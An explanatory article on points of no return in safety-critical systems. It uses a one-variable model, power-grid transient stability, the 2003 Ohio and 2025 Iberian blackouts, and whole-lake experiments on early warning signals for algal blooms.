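# Points of no return in safety-critical systems: telling early intervention from late

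## What a point of no return is

A point of no return is the last state from which the available interventions can still bring a system back to safety. For an aircraft crossing an ocean, it is the last position from which the aircraft has enough fuel to return to the airfield it left. The engines run as before when the aircraft passes this position, and the passengers notice nothing, but the aircraft can no longer get back by turning round. A tanker that could refuel it in the air would move the position further out or eliminate it.

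Ecologists, climate scientists and power engineers study points of no return because some of the systems they work on can fail permanently, or for so long that the failure is effectively permanent. Artificial intelligence researchers have begun to study them too, both for robots in the middle of a task and for human control over AI systems. An intervention helps only if it comes early enough, and judging what is early enough requires some idea of where the point of no return lies. Most of the vocabulary comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, the study of how things change over time under a given rule. One small example can introduce nearly all of these terms.

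### A system left alone

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describe where it is at one moment: the speeds of the generators in a power grid, say, or the amount of algae in a lake. In the example the state is a single number, x. At x = 0 the system is safe, at x = 1 it has failed, and in between it moves by itself according to the rule

dx/dt = x(x − 0.3)(1 − x)

The left-hand side is the speed at which x changes. At x = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.2 × (−0.1) × 0.8 = −0.016, so x falls back towards 0. At x = 0.4, it is +0.024, so x rises towards 1. On a graph of speed against x, the curve is below the axis between 0 and 0.30 and above it between 0.30 and 1.

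A basin of attraction is the set of all states from which a system, left alone, ends up in the same long-run condition. The example has two basins, since the system falls to 0 from any state below 0.30 and rises to 1 from any state above it. The boundary between two basins is called a separatrix, and here it is the single value 0.30.

The state of a system is often pictured as a ball in a landscape of valleys and peaks, as in Hughes et al. (2013) for ecosystems. Each valley floor is a long-run condition, and the ridge between two valleys is the separatrix. For a rule with one variable, the landscape is easy to work out because the downhill slope at each point equals the speed at which the state changes. The example has a shallow valley at 0, a ridge at 0.30 and a deep valley at 1, and the climb out of the deep valley is about ten times as high as the climb out of the shallow one. *Tipping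 points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) points out that an exact landscape usually does not exist when there are many variables. Mathematicians then use a generalised substitute.

Near the ridge the system barely moves. It takes about 13 time units to reach 0.50 from 0.31, and about 24 from 0.301. A system at 0.299, which recovers, would look almost the same on a gauge as one at 0.301, which does not.

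### What an intervention changes

Suppose an operator can apply a steady corrective push of 0.05, which lowers the speed at every x by that amount. At x = 0.40 the system's own drift towards failure is 0.024, so the push outweighs it and x falls. At x = 0.60 the drift is 0.072, so x keeps rising, though more slowly. The two balance at x = 0.50, since 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. The point of no return for this operator is therefore 0.50, although the separatrix of the system without the push is at 0.30. A system between 0.30 and 0.50 would fail without the push but recovers with it.

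The drift is strongest at about x = 0.73, where it reaches roughly 0.085. A stronger push overcomes the drift at every value of x, even at x = 1, so there is no point of no return. The table gives the boundary for several push strengths and the time an unaided system takes to reach it.

| Strength of the push | Point of no return | Time left from x = 0.35 | Time left from x = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
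| no push | 0.30 | already past | already past |
| 0.02 | 0.38 | 2.3 | already past |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.65 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| above about 0.085 | none | no limit | no limit |

Those times are the window in which the push has to begin, and most responses take a while to begin. The lead time of an alarm is the time between the alarm and the point of no return. An alarm is actionable if its lead time is long enough for the response to work. For example, an operator might have the push of 0.05 but need four time units to start it. An alarm at x = 0.35 gives a lead time of 5.8, so the push starts when x is about 0.43, and it succeeds. An alarm at x = 0.40 gives a lead time of 2.8, and x has passed 0.50 by the time the push starts. The two alarms are equally good as predictions, since both systems would have failed unaided, but only the alarm at 0.35 is actionable for this operator.

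Whether an intervention is early or late thus depends on the state of the system and the intervention's strength and delay, not on the calendar date. For example, a push of 0.02 is too late at x = 0.40 even with no delay, but a push of 0.10 is still in time at x = 0.90.

In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) also found that the point of no return depends on how quickly managers can act. They modeled a fishery that could collapse because of angling, which managers can cut back quickly, or building along the shore, which they can undo only gradually. Managers who could only undo building had to act well before the collapse began, while those who could cut back angling could still avert it once it was under way.

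In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, the "viability kernel" is the set of all states from which some permitted sequence of actions keeps the system within acceptable limits for ever. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) explains that outside the kernel, even the most severe control cannot keep the system within those limits. The remaining remedies all redefine the problem by accepting looser limits, changing how the system itself works, or allowing stronger controls than those first permitted. In the example, a push above 0.085 is a stronger control of this kind.

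*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with ducklings on a river. In the nest they are safe without effort. On the calm water around it they drift downstream unless they swim, and no duckling can swim back up a waterfall. Below some of the falls there are calm stretches where a duckling can stay safe as long as it keeps swimming, but it can never return to the nest. A system can therefore stay in acceptable conditions through continued effort after it has lost the ability to return to a state that is safe without effort. The worst regions, called trenches, are those from which no available action leads back to acceptable conditions.

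In the example, a given push either works or fails, but most real systems are subject to chance. For them, the useful quantity is recoverability, the probability that a system in a given state still reaches a good outcome under a stated policy or intervention. Robotics researchers can estimate it directly by saving a moment partway through a simulated task and running it forward many times. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this for 66 failed runs of one robot controller. It counted a saved moment as recoverable if a deliberately cautious estimate put the chance of success at one half or better. When the robot simply carried on, 14 of the 66 runs contained such a moment, and 34 did when a scripted recovery manoeuvre was also allowed. The increase came from the added response, since the robot's states were the same in both counts. Under other test conditions the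 same manoeuvre lowered the chance of success, so an intervention can also take a system further from safety.

Defining a point of no return by the probability of success requires a cut-off. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), another study of robot controllers, places the point at the earliest tested moment after which the estimated chance of success never again exceeds 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 would put it earlier in many runs. Either cut-off is valid, but studies that use different ones will give different measurements of how late an alarm came.

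### Where the system is, and what conditions it is under

So far the rule has stayed fixed while x moved. In most real systems the rule also changes, because outside conditions, called parameters, change. For example, more nutrients wash into a lake, or greenhouse gases build up in the air. In our example, the parameter could be a steady outside pressure p, which adds to the speed at every value of x and so pushes the system towards failure. As p rises slowly from zero, the safe resting value rises from 0 and the separatrix falls from 0.30. When p reaches about 0.019, they meet near x = 0.14 and disappear, and at any higher p the system has no safe resting state.

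A tipping point is a value of an outside condition at which a small further change moves the system to a different long-run condition. In the example it is p = 0.019. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar definition from earlier climate research, which also requires the large change to show up within a stated period of observation. Other writers use looser definitions. Hastings and colleagues begin from a widespread one that calls a tipping point "a state of the system", which makes it easy to confuse the position of the ball with the shape of the ground.

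A system can cross either boundary without crossing the other. At x = 0.40 and p = 0, the system is heading for failure even though conditions could not be better. If p instead jumps from 0 to 0.025, well past the tipping point, while x is still at 0, x takes about 30 time units to climb to 0.30. If p drops back to 0 before then, x returns to 0. Theorists call this temporary crossing of the tipping point an overshoot. Hastings and colleagues make the same point about coral reefs, explaining that ecosystems can respond so slowly that quick action could still save one that has in effect already tipped.

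The distinction also matters for interpreting early warning signals, which are statistics computed from observations that should rise before a transition. The best-known signals are based on critical slowing down, in which some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. These signals track the weakening of the safe state as p rises, but they don't measure whether x has already crossed the separatrix.

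Once the system has failed, lowering p to just below 0.019, or even to zero, does not restore it, because x = 1 is also stable under those conditions. Recovery requires lowering p to −0.085, which is the corrective push given in the table. This is called hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change requires taking the outside condition back past the point where the change occurred. Between −0.085 and 0.019, the system can rest in either state, depending on its history. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* attributes hysteresis in ecosystems to self-reinforcing processes that maintain each state once it is established.

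### Three ways across

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) sorted the ways a system can leave its safe state into three types, and most later work uses their names for these types.

Bifurcation-induced tipping occurs when conditions slowly change past a bifurcation, a value at which resting states appear, disappear or lose their stability. In the example, p slowly passes 0.019, the safe state disappears, and the system has to move elsewhere.

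Noise-induced tipping can happen without any change in conditions, because random shocks can push the state over the separatrix. In the example, this could be a single jolt of more than 0.30, or several smaller ones that come too quickly for the system to settle between them.

Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to follow. Suppose the whole graph, including the safe state, the separatrix and the failed state, slides steadily down the x axis. At speeds below about 0.019 per time unit, the system trails a little behind the safe state and stays in its basin. At higher speeds, the separatrix overtakes the system, even though a safe state exists at every moment.

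The value 0.019 appears again because, to an observer moving with the graph, a steady slide looks exactly like a constant outside pressure. Ashwin and colleagues use this change of viewpoint to solve one of their own examples. It doesn't work when the speed of the slide varies.

*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) describes a model of plants and the animals that graze on them. If the plants' growth rate rises slowly, the grazers thrive. If it rises too quickly, the plants become tall and dense, which makes them poorer food and harder to graze, and the grazers die out even though plants are plentiful. The final growth rate can be the same in both cases, so anyone watching only for a dangerous level of plant growth would miss the danger, which comes from how quickly the rate rises.

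In practice, the three ways mix. As p nears its tipping point, the basin shrinks. At p = 0.015, the distance from the safe state to the separatrix has fallen from 0.30 to about 0.14, so a much smaller shock can push the system across. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, describe the result as a race, because the expected wait for a noise-induced transition gets shorter while the observer is still collecting the data needed to detect the approaching tipping point. Hastings and colleagues have since extended the list to seven mechanisms, including single large shocks and disturbances that do harm only at certain moments of a natural cycle, and they add that any real event will have features of more than one.

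### No way back, or only a slow one

People use "irreversible" in two senses. In the strict sense, no available action ever brings the system back. In the example, this is true of a system at x = 1 if the strongest available push is 0.05, because x improves to about 0.91 and stays there however long the operator keeps pushing. In the everyday sense, the system can be brought back, but only slowly or with a lot of effort. A push of 0.09 takes about 40 time units to bring the system from x = 1 to below 0.30, where the operator can stop pushing. A push of 0.05 applied at x = 0.40 would have taken 2.7 time units. If effort is measured as strength times duration, the late rescue takes about 27 times as much.

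Writers on ecosystems often do not separate changes that are difficult to reverse from changes that are impossible to reverse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes changes that may be difficult or impossible to reverse on timescales that matter to managers. This is a fair warning, but it does not tell a manager whether to prepare for a long repair or a permanent change. *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) uses a model of a polluted lake to argue that the image of a brink is misleading. It proposes instead a slippery slope that people can climb again, where the time needed for restoration depends strongly on how late the policy comes and how slowly people carry it out.

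Showing that a state is strictly irreversible is hard, because it means showing that no sequence of actions can undo it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for robots, labels a state irreversible only after a systematic search has found no way back. This rule guards against hasty labels, but a failed search rules out only the routes it tried, and an untried one might still work.

The most obvious remedy is to reverse the conditions that caused the trouble. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek tested this in a model of plants and grazers. They raised plant growth by different amounts and at different speeds, and compared runs in which it stayed high with runs in which it came back down. (Their "points of no return" are therefore combinations of size and speed, whereas the term otherwise refers to a state.) The reversal saved the grazers for some combinations but had no effect for others,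 because the grazers had already fallen behind while plant growth was still rising. They also found a third possibility, in which the system would survive the change but returning to the old conditions tips it. Even the right kind of action therefore doesn't always help, and its effect needs to be checked for each system.

### The three questions

In the example a few lines of arithmetic settle everything, because the rule is known exactly. Few real systems come that close. Engineers know the equations of a power grid well enough to calculate its boundary. For a lake or an ocean current, scientists have to infer it from signals. The developers of an AI model can save a training run and repeat it from an earlier point, and researchers can do the same with a software agent or a simulated robot. The development of AI as a whole has a single history, which nobody can run twice, and there people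 have only models to reason with. The same three questions apply to each of these cases:

1. Where does the boundary lie, and for which interventions?
2. Could anyone have seen it before the system crossed it?
3. Did acting earlier change the outcome, compared with taking the same action later?

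## A power grid after a fault: a boundary that can be calculated

Engineers know the equations of a generator well enough to calculate its point of no return to within a few thousandths of a second. A large generator contains a heavy rotor, which a turbine turns in time with every other generator on the network. This shared rhythm is called synchronism. The rotor runs slightly ahead of the rhythm of the grid, by an angle δ, and the electrical power it delivers depends on that angle:

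Pe = Pmax sin δ

The angle acts like the twist in an elastic shaft. Power transfer increases with the angle up to 90 degrees and decreases beyond that.

### Why a generator falls out of step

When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit close to the generator, the voltage there collapses and the generator can deliver almost no power, but the turbine keeps driving it. A steam turbine takes seconds to respond, while the electrical side responds in milliseconds, so NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, an Indian engineering course text, treats the turbine's power as constant throughout. The power the generator can't deliver speeds up the rotor, and the angle grows.

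Circuit breakers then disconnect the short circuit, which engineers call clearing the fault. The angle is now larger than before the fault, so the generator delivers more power than the turbine supplies, and the rotor slows down. But it is still turning faster than the grid, so the angle keeps growing for a while. If the rotor loses all its extra speed in time, it swings back and settles. If the angle first grows so large that the generator again delivers less power than the turbine supplies, the rotor speeds up again and falls out of step with the grid. A longer fault gives the rotor more extra speed to lose and leaves a smaller range of angles in which to lose it.

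### The critical clearing time

The rotor's motion follows the swing equation:

(2H/ωs) d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe

Pm is the turbine's power, as a fraction of the generator's rating ("per unit"). H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotor could supply the full rated power. ωs is the normal speed, 2π × 50 = 314 radians per second on a 50 Hz grid. Multiplying both sides by dδ/dt and integrating gives

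(H/ωs)(dδ/dt)² = ∫ (Pm − Pe) dδ

The left-hand side is zero before the fault, when the rotor turns exactly with the grid, and again at the peak of the swing, so the integral between those two moments must be zero. This condition is called the equal-area criterion because, on a graph of power against angle, the area between the two power curves while the rotor speeds up must equal the area while it slows down.

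Take a generator with Pm = 1, H = 5 seconds and an initial angle δ0 of 30 degrees. Since sin 30° is one half, Pmax is 2. Suppose that no power gets out during the fault and that clearing it restores the network completely. The accelerating area is then 1 × (δc − δ0), where δc is the angle at clearing. The rotor can slow down only until 150 degrees, where the delivered power falls back to 1, so the largest possible decelerating area is 2(cos δc − cos 150°) − (150° − δc), with the angles outside the cosines in radians. Setting the two areas equal gives

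cos δc = (Pm/Pmax)(π − 2δ0) − cos δ0 = 1.047 − 0.866 = 0.181

The critical angle is therefore about 79.6 degrees. During the fault the rotor accelerates steadily at ωsPm/2H = 31.4 radians per second squared, so δ = δ0 + 15.7t². It covers the 0.865 radians from 30 to 79.6 degrees in about 0.235 seconds, which is the critical clearing time. According to NPTEL, a breaker takes five or six cycles to open, or 0.10 to 0.12 seconds at 50 Hz, so a breaker that works normally leaves a margin of more than 0.1 seconds.

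If the breakers clear the fault at 0.20 seconds, the angle is 66 degrees. The accelerating area is 0.63 and the available decelerating area is 1.08, so the angle peaks at about 104 degrees and the rotor swings back. If they clear it at 0.27 seconds, the angle is 96 degrees. The accelerating area is then 1.15 and the available decelerating area only 0.59, so the rotor passes 150 degrees and loses synchronism. Yet this rotor also slows down for the first 0.14 seconds after clearing, and initially it decelerates more sharply than the one that recovers. An operator who could see only whether the speed was falling would think the breakers had acted in time.

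The state is a pair of numbers, angle and speed. The critical time is when the fault carries that state across the separatrix, the boundary of the restored network's basin of attraction. The table repeats the calculation with one thing changed in each row.

| Change to the example | Critical angle | Critical time | Clearing at 0.20 s | Clearing at 0.27 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.6° | 0.235 s | stays in step | falls out |
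| turbine at 80% power | 89.4° | 0.302 s | stays in step | stays in step |
| half the inertia | 79.6° | 0.166 s | falls out | falls out |
| weaker network after clearing (Pmax = 1.5) | 59.1° | 0.180 s | falls out | falls out |
| braking resistor absorbs 0.6 per unit from clearing until the swings die down | 98.1° | 0.275 s | stays in step | stays in step |

The generator is in the same state at 0.27 seconds in the first and last rows. It survives in the last row only because a stronger response is available. The second row shows a cheaper remedy, running the generator below full power, but the operator has to choose it before any fault occurs.

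The example leaves out friction and automatic voltage control, and it assumes a grid so large that one generator cannot disturb it. Lecture notes from Texas A&M University (2025) describe a version for several interacting generators, in which engineers calculate the energy at the equivalent of the 150-degree point and compare it with the system's energy. This method avoids repeated simulation but limits how detailed the model can be.

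According to *Maximal Positive Invariant Set Determination for Transient Stability Assessment in Power Systems* (2018), grid operators constantly run detailed simulations of what would follow the loss of any single component, and act beforehand if the result is unstable. *Transient Stability Analysis of Power Systems via Occupation Measures* (Josz, Molzahn and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to avoid much of this simulation by calculating two boundaries, one on either side of the true one. The grid recovers from every state within the inner boundary and from none beyond the outer one, so only states between the two need a simulation.

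### The general method

Control engineers have extended the same idea to systems with many possible interventions. They define the failed states, then work backwards to find every state from which the system could end up in one. Together these form the backward reachable set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The failed states are those in which the aircraft are closer than that. The backward reachable set also includes every state from which one aircraft could cause a collision whatever the other did. The remaining states, where the right action can still prevent failure, form the viability kernel.

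The standard calculation has three steps:

1. A computer lays a grid over all the possible states and gives each point its distance from failure, with negative numbers for states that have already failed.
2. It steps backwards in time. For each point, it finds the permitted action that leads to the highest value a moment later, assuming the worst possible disturbance, and keeps the lower of that value and the point's own distance.
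3. It repeats this until the values stop changing.

The final value at a point is the closest the system will come to failure if the operator does everything right. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that no action prevents failure from a point whose value is negative. The point of no return is therefore the line where the value passes through zero. The calculation also gives the best action at every point, which provides a rescue plan.

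To calculate the boundary, engineers need equations for the system's motion, firm limits on the controls and disturbances, and a precise definition of failure. An error in any of these puts the boundary in the wrong place. Even with perfect information, they can do the calculation only for a system with few variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the number of points in a computational grid with 101 points per variable. Two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 10⁸ and six need more than 10¹². Storing one number at each point of the six-variable grid takes several terabytes.

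Calculations over a grid of possible states can handle only about five or six variables, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), and even small problems take seconds to minutes, which is too long during an emergency. Each generator adds at least two variables, its angle and its speed, so three generators already reach that limit.

Switches make the boundary harder to calculate. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) studies systems that jump between modes of operation, as a network does each time a breaker opens. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of modes. Ten breakers that can each be open or closed give 1,024 modes, which require about a million times as much computation as a single mode. For such systems in general, no procedure is guaranteed to find the exact boundary.

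Researchers have several ways around the problem of size, all with drawbacks. Some systems can be split into smaller parts that are solved separately, which Bansal and colleagues report worked for a drone with ten variables. *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026) cites dissertations that split large power networks this way and deliberately draw cautious boundaries. A cautious boundary counts some recoverable states as lost, which is usually the safer mistake, though it can trigger unnecessary interventions. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) replaces the computational grid with random sampling and handles a pursuit game with 45 variables, for which a grid would need about 10⁹⁰ cells. That test shows that the method runs at this size, but there was no exact solution to check whether its boundary is right.

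### Ohio, 14 August 2003

A spreading blackout is much harder to calculate than a single fault, because each line or generator that disconnects changes the equations for the rest. The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). It began in northern Ohio, on the utility FirstEnergy's network. From 15:05, three of its high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected one after another, and the remaining lines had to carry more and more power.

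The Task Force judged that by about 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could still have averted the blackout. Nobody tried this. The amount required was rising quickly, and it may already have been too late. Silverstein, one of the investigators, sounded more confident in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, saying that had FirstEnergy disconnected 1,500 megawatts, "it would have been a local Ohio problem".

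In *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, its final report of July 2004, the industry's reliability body, NERC, put the boundary twenty minutes later, at the loss of the Sammis-Star line at 16:05:57. After that, the cascade "would have been difficult or impossible to stop with installed protection and controls". The two times need not conflict, because the earlier one concerns a decision that people had to take and carry out, while NERC's concerns the automatic equipment on the network that day. NERC also noted that the area lacked equipment that disconnects customers automatically when the voltage drops, and recommended studying whether such equipment could slow or stop a cascade.

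Neither time came from a calculation like the one for a single generator. Investigators had trouble even simulating the day, because the utilities' models of demand were inaccurate and their recorders' clocks were not synchronized.

Standard tools could have shown that the boundary was approaching. NERC found that contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if one more component failed, would have alerted FirstEnergy's operators if it had run every 5 to 15 minutes. With correct data, the regional coordinator's monitoring tool would have flagged a dangerous overload as early as 15:10, 36 minutes before the doubtful last chance identified by the Task Force.

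But FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working at 14:14, and its operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect it. Scores of routine alarms would have been normal that afternoon, but the operators received no new ones and took that as a good sign. NERC listed the lack of a check on the alarm system among the causes of the blackout, along with overgrown trees.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

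The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal took seconds. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) give this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
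| 12:33:19 | frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | all alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The problem was excessive voltage. Many generators help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. When the voltage gets too high, protective equipment disconnects these generators, which raises the voltage further and causes more of them to disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal. The Spanish limit was close to the level at which generators disconnect, so a small rise above it could start this cycle.

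The operator had a suitable remedy in shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use. Staff had disconnected reactors earlier, when oscillations in the grid had pulled the voltage down, and had to reconnect them by hand. ENTSO-E concluded that staff could not have connected the remaining capacity in time. The second loss of generation came only 19 seconds after the first. The point of no return for this intervention was probably before the first generators disconnected.

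Automatic load shedding acted in time in both countries, but it failed. The problem in Spain was excess voltage, which cutting off customers could not fix and probably made worse, since lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Load shedding would have been the right response in Ohio, where the lines were overloaded.

The voltage was unsettled well before 12:32. ENTSO-E dates the first significant variations to 10:30, and Bialek (2026), in slides for a talk at Cambridge, stresses that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. He blames the slow response on the manual reactors and on transformers that are designed to adjust only after a delay. He says the response was weak partly because only ten conventional power stations were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south. The operators could not tell from these two hours of unsettled voltage how near the boundary was. Their measures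 to calm the oscillations worked but also raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range at that point.

Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, according to the section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026). The European incident scale counts only voltage violations that last longer than 30 seconds, so this one was too short to meet the official definition.

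The investigators cannot fully reconstruct the sequence afterwards either. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's caveats that some clocks were not synchronised accurately enough to establish the exact order of events, and that some owners had no fault recordings to explain why their generators disconnected.

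## A lake on the way to an algal bloom: warning signals tested by experiment

No equations describe a lake as reliably as the swing equation describes a generator. Fish, mud, weather and dozens of species of algae affect one another, and biologists cannot measure them well enough to calculate a separatrix. Ecologists therefore look for signs in a lake's behaviour that it is approaching that boundary. Some lakes are small enough that researchers can test these signs by deliberately pushing one lake towards the boundary and comparing it with an untouched lake nearby.

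### Why a shallow lake can flip

In a clear, shallow lake, sunlight reaches the bottom and lets plants grow. The plants hold the mud in place, which helps keep the water clear. When fertiliser or sewage adds phosphorus and nitrogen, algae multiply and shade the plants. If the plants die back, wind stirs up the bare mud, bottom-feeding fish root through it, and the water becomes too murky for the plants to return. Each state maintains itself, so the lake can have two basins of attraction at the same nutrient level.

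The algae that take over are often cyanobacteria (blue-green algae), some of which are poisonous. *Combatting cyanobacteria with hydrogen peroxide*, a laboratory study of a treatment for them, points out that they make the water murkier than other algae do for the same amount of phosphorus and compete well in dim light. A lake therefore clears only when nutrients fall well below the level at which it turned murky, an effect called hysteresis. Cutting nutrients alone often fails, and managers then have to change the fish population too. Nutrient levels can also take a long time to fall, because phosphorus stored in the lake bed and in farm soils keeps leaking into the water. In models, the leak from soils can last for centuries.

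Not all lakes behave like this. In one large, deep lake where phosphorus rose and later fell, the diatoms, a common group of algae, recovered about as quickly as the phosphorus declined, with no hysteresis. Proving that a particular lake has two stable states is difficult, and for most lakes nobody has done it.

### Critical slowing down

Suppose something small disturbs a lake, such as a storm that washes in some extra nutrients. Let y be the distance between the lake's state and its resting state. For small disturbances the lake returns at a speed proportional to that distance:

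dy/dt = −ky

At a recovery rate of k per day, a fraction exp(−k) of the disturbance is left after one day. That fraction is 37 per cent when k = 1.0 and 90 per cent when k = 0.1.

Near a tipping point, k falls. On a graph of speed against state, k is the steepness of the curve where it crosses down through zero at the safe state. The curve crosses back up through zero at the separatrix. As conditions worsen, these two crossings move closer together, and at the tipping point they merge into one point, where the curve touches the axis without crossing it. The slope there is zero, so k is also zero and a small disturbance hardly fades.

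Ecologists don't have to disturb the lake themselves to measure this, because the weather does it every day. Let the random shocks have a variance of σ² per day. Today's y is then exp(−k) times yesterday's, plus whatever shocks have arrived since. The correlation between one day's value and the next, called the lag-one autocorrelation, is therefore exp(−k). The variance V of y settles where two effects balance. The shocks add σ² a day, and recovery removes 2kV a day, since y shrinks at the rate k and its square shrinks twice as fast. This gives

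V = σ²/2k

If k falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance becomes ten times as large. Much of their appeal is that researchers can calculate both from a series of ordinary measurements, without a model of the lake.

The one-variable system used earlier to introduce basins and tipping points shows when the rise comes. Its safe state disappears when the outside pressure p reaches 0.019.

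| Pressure, as a share of its tipping value | Recovery rate k | Lag-one autocorrelation | Variance, compared with no pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.87 | 2.1 times |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.92 | 3.5 times |
| 99% | 0.03 | 0.97 | 11 times |

Halfway to the tipping point, the autocorrelation has risen by only 0.07. An estimate of it from 50 readings is typically off by about 0.1, so an observer would probably miss the rise. The variance has grown by 50% at that point, and most of its increase comes in the last tenth of the way there.

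The formulas also show how the statistics can mislead. The variance rises if σ² rises, so a stormy summer can look like a loss of resilience even though k has not changed. Weather that persists from day to day can also raise the autocorrelation without any change in k. The derivation assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the lake to stay close to its resting state.

### Adding bass to a lake

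Peter Lake and Paul Lake are neighbouring lakes on a university research site in northern Michigan, and ecologists have experimented on Peter Lake since the 1980s. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) used Peter Lake for the first test of these signals on a whole food web in the wild. Over three years they gradually added largemouth bass, the top predator, to Peter Lake and monitored Paul Lake as a reference.

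The researchers expected a switch because of how bass and sunfish interact. Adult bass eat sunfish, but sunfish compete with young bass for food. While there are few adult bass, the sunfish keep most young bass from growing up. Once there are enough adults to keep the sunfish down, the young bass survive and the number of adults grows by itself. This switch happened in Peter Lake in the third year. The warning signals had appeared there more than a year before the new food web was fully in place, both in the prey fish and in the zooplankton and algae further down the food chain. No such signals appeared in Paul Lake.

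The result showed that the theory can work in a real ecosystem. It didn't show whether the warning came early enough to be useful, because the researchers wanted to cause the switch and did not try to stop it. The warning came more than a year before the transition ended, but the lead over the point of no return may have been much shorter, since a food web can be past saving long before it has finished changing.

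### Stopping the fertiliser

In the summer of 2015 the researchers tried acting on a warning. The experiment, published in PNAS in 2017, used three lakes. They fertilised Peter Lake and a third lake, and left Paul Lake alone. They planned to stop fertilising Peter Lake as soon as the warning signals appeared, but to continue in the third lake regardless.

Peter Lake received 3.0 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, ten times its natural supply, along with nitrogen (Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, 2019, *Long-term studies and reproducibility*). The lake covers 2.7 hectares, so this came to only about 80 grams of phosphorus a day.

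Each day the researchers calculated the variance and autocorrelation for Peter Lake over a rolling window of the most recent data and compared them with those for Paul Lake. They kept a running score of the evidence that the two lakes were becoming less alike. They had fixed the stopping rule beforehand, so they could not choose what counted as an alarm after seeing how the summer turned out. They accepted that the alarm might come too late to prevent repeated blooms of cyanobacteria in Peter Lake.

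The researchers stopped adding nutrients to Peter Lake on 30 June, after 28 days, when the warning signals appeared. The algae soon declined, and the lake became similar to Paul Lake. The third lake had a large bloom. Pace said in a University of Virginia news release that the warnings had come more than two weeks before the bloom. Carpenter told WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, that the method could give between two and about six weeks' notice, compared with a few days for earlier forecasts.

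### How far one reversal can be generalised

The experiment compared acting at the alarm with never acting. The researchers did not test stopping two or four weeks after the alarm in any lake, so the experiment cannot show that stopping on 30 June was necessary. Peter Lake's history provides some of the missing evidence. Pace and colleagues report that the lake received extra nutrients in nine summers between 1993 and 2015. In eight of them, the additions lasted between 71 and 87 days, at up to twice the daily dose of 2015. The water held an average of 13.7 milligrams of phosphorus per cubic metre in the springs after fertilised summers, compared with 13.3 after other summers. The extra nutrients were gone by the following year, even when the team had kept adding them until late August.

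The early stop in 2015 therefore probably prevented a summer bloom in Peter Lake. It's unlikely to have saved the lake from a lasting change, since none of the longer additions seems to have caused one. These doses may never have brought the lake as a whole near a point of no return.

It is also uncertain how bad the bloom would have been. In 2014, Peter Lake received the same daily dose for 87 days and grew far fewer algae than the researchers had expected from its earlier summers. The water was unusually dark in 2013 and 2014, which let in less light. In June 2015 the algae were clearly building up, with an average of 15.6 milligrams of chlorophyll per cubic metre, compared with averages below 10 in most unfertilised summers. The bloom in the third lake suggests that Peter Lake was heading the same way, but lakes differ, and Peter Lake itself had responded differently a year earlier.

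Across seven of the nine fertilised summers, the amount of algae rose roughly in proportion to the dose. A sharp threshold should produce little change at low doses and a jump at higher ones. Summer averages could hide a jump lasting only a few weeks, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that Peter Lake has two stable states. The lake also lacks the shallow-water mechanism described above, because it's deep for its size, at 5.7 metres on average.

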